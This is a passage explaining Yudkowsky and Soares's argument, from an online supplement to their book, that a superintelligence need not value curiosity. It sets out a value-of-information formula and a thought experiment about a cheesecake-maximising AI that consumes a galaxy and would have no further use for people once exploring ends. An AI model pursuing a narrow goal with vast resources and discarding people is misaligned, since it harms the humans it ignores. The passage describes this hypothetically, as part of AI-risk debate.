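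The argument also assumes that a superintelligence would go on wanting to learn. Yudkowsky and Soares dispute this in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another online supplement to their book. They agree that any capable mind needs to investigate things, but say that it could do so by calculating the value of information, without enjoying discovery. In a simple case, it would try something new as long as

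(chance of an improvement) × (size of the improvement) × (number of future uses) > cost of trying.

One objection is that nobody can calculate the value of a discovery they have not imagined. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a mind could learn from experience which kinds of oddity tend to be worth investigating, and set aside time for those. People's instincts already work a little like this, since a strange squawk from the bathroom makes them more curious than a discoloured patch of ground.

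Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants only to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to work with. It might spend a million years and an entire galaxy trying every plausible recipe, along with any technology that might help. Once it expected only negligible improvements, it would make the best cheesecake it had found for the rest of time. People who could surprise it might be of some use while it was exploring, but not afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI could value discovery for its own sake if its designers knew how to build it that way. They don't expect a mind that started without this value to adopt it later, because spending time on curiosity would leave it with less cheesecake.
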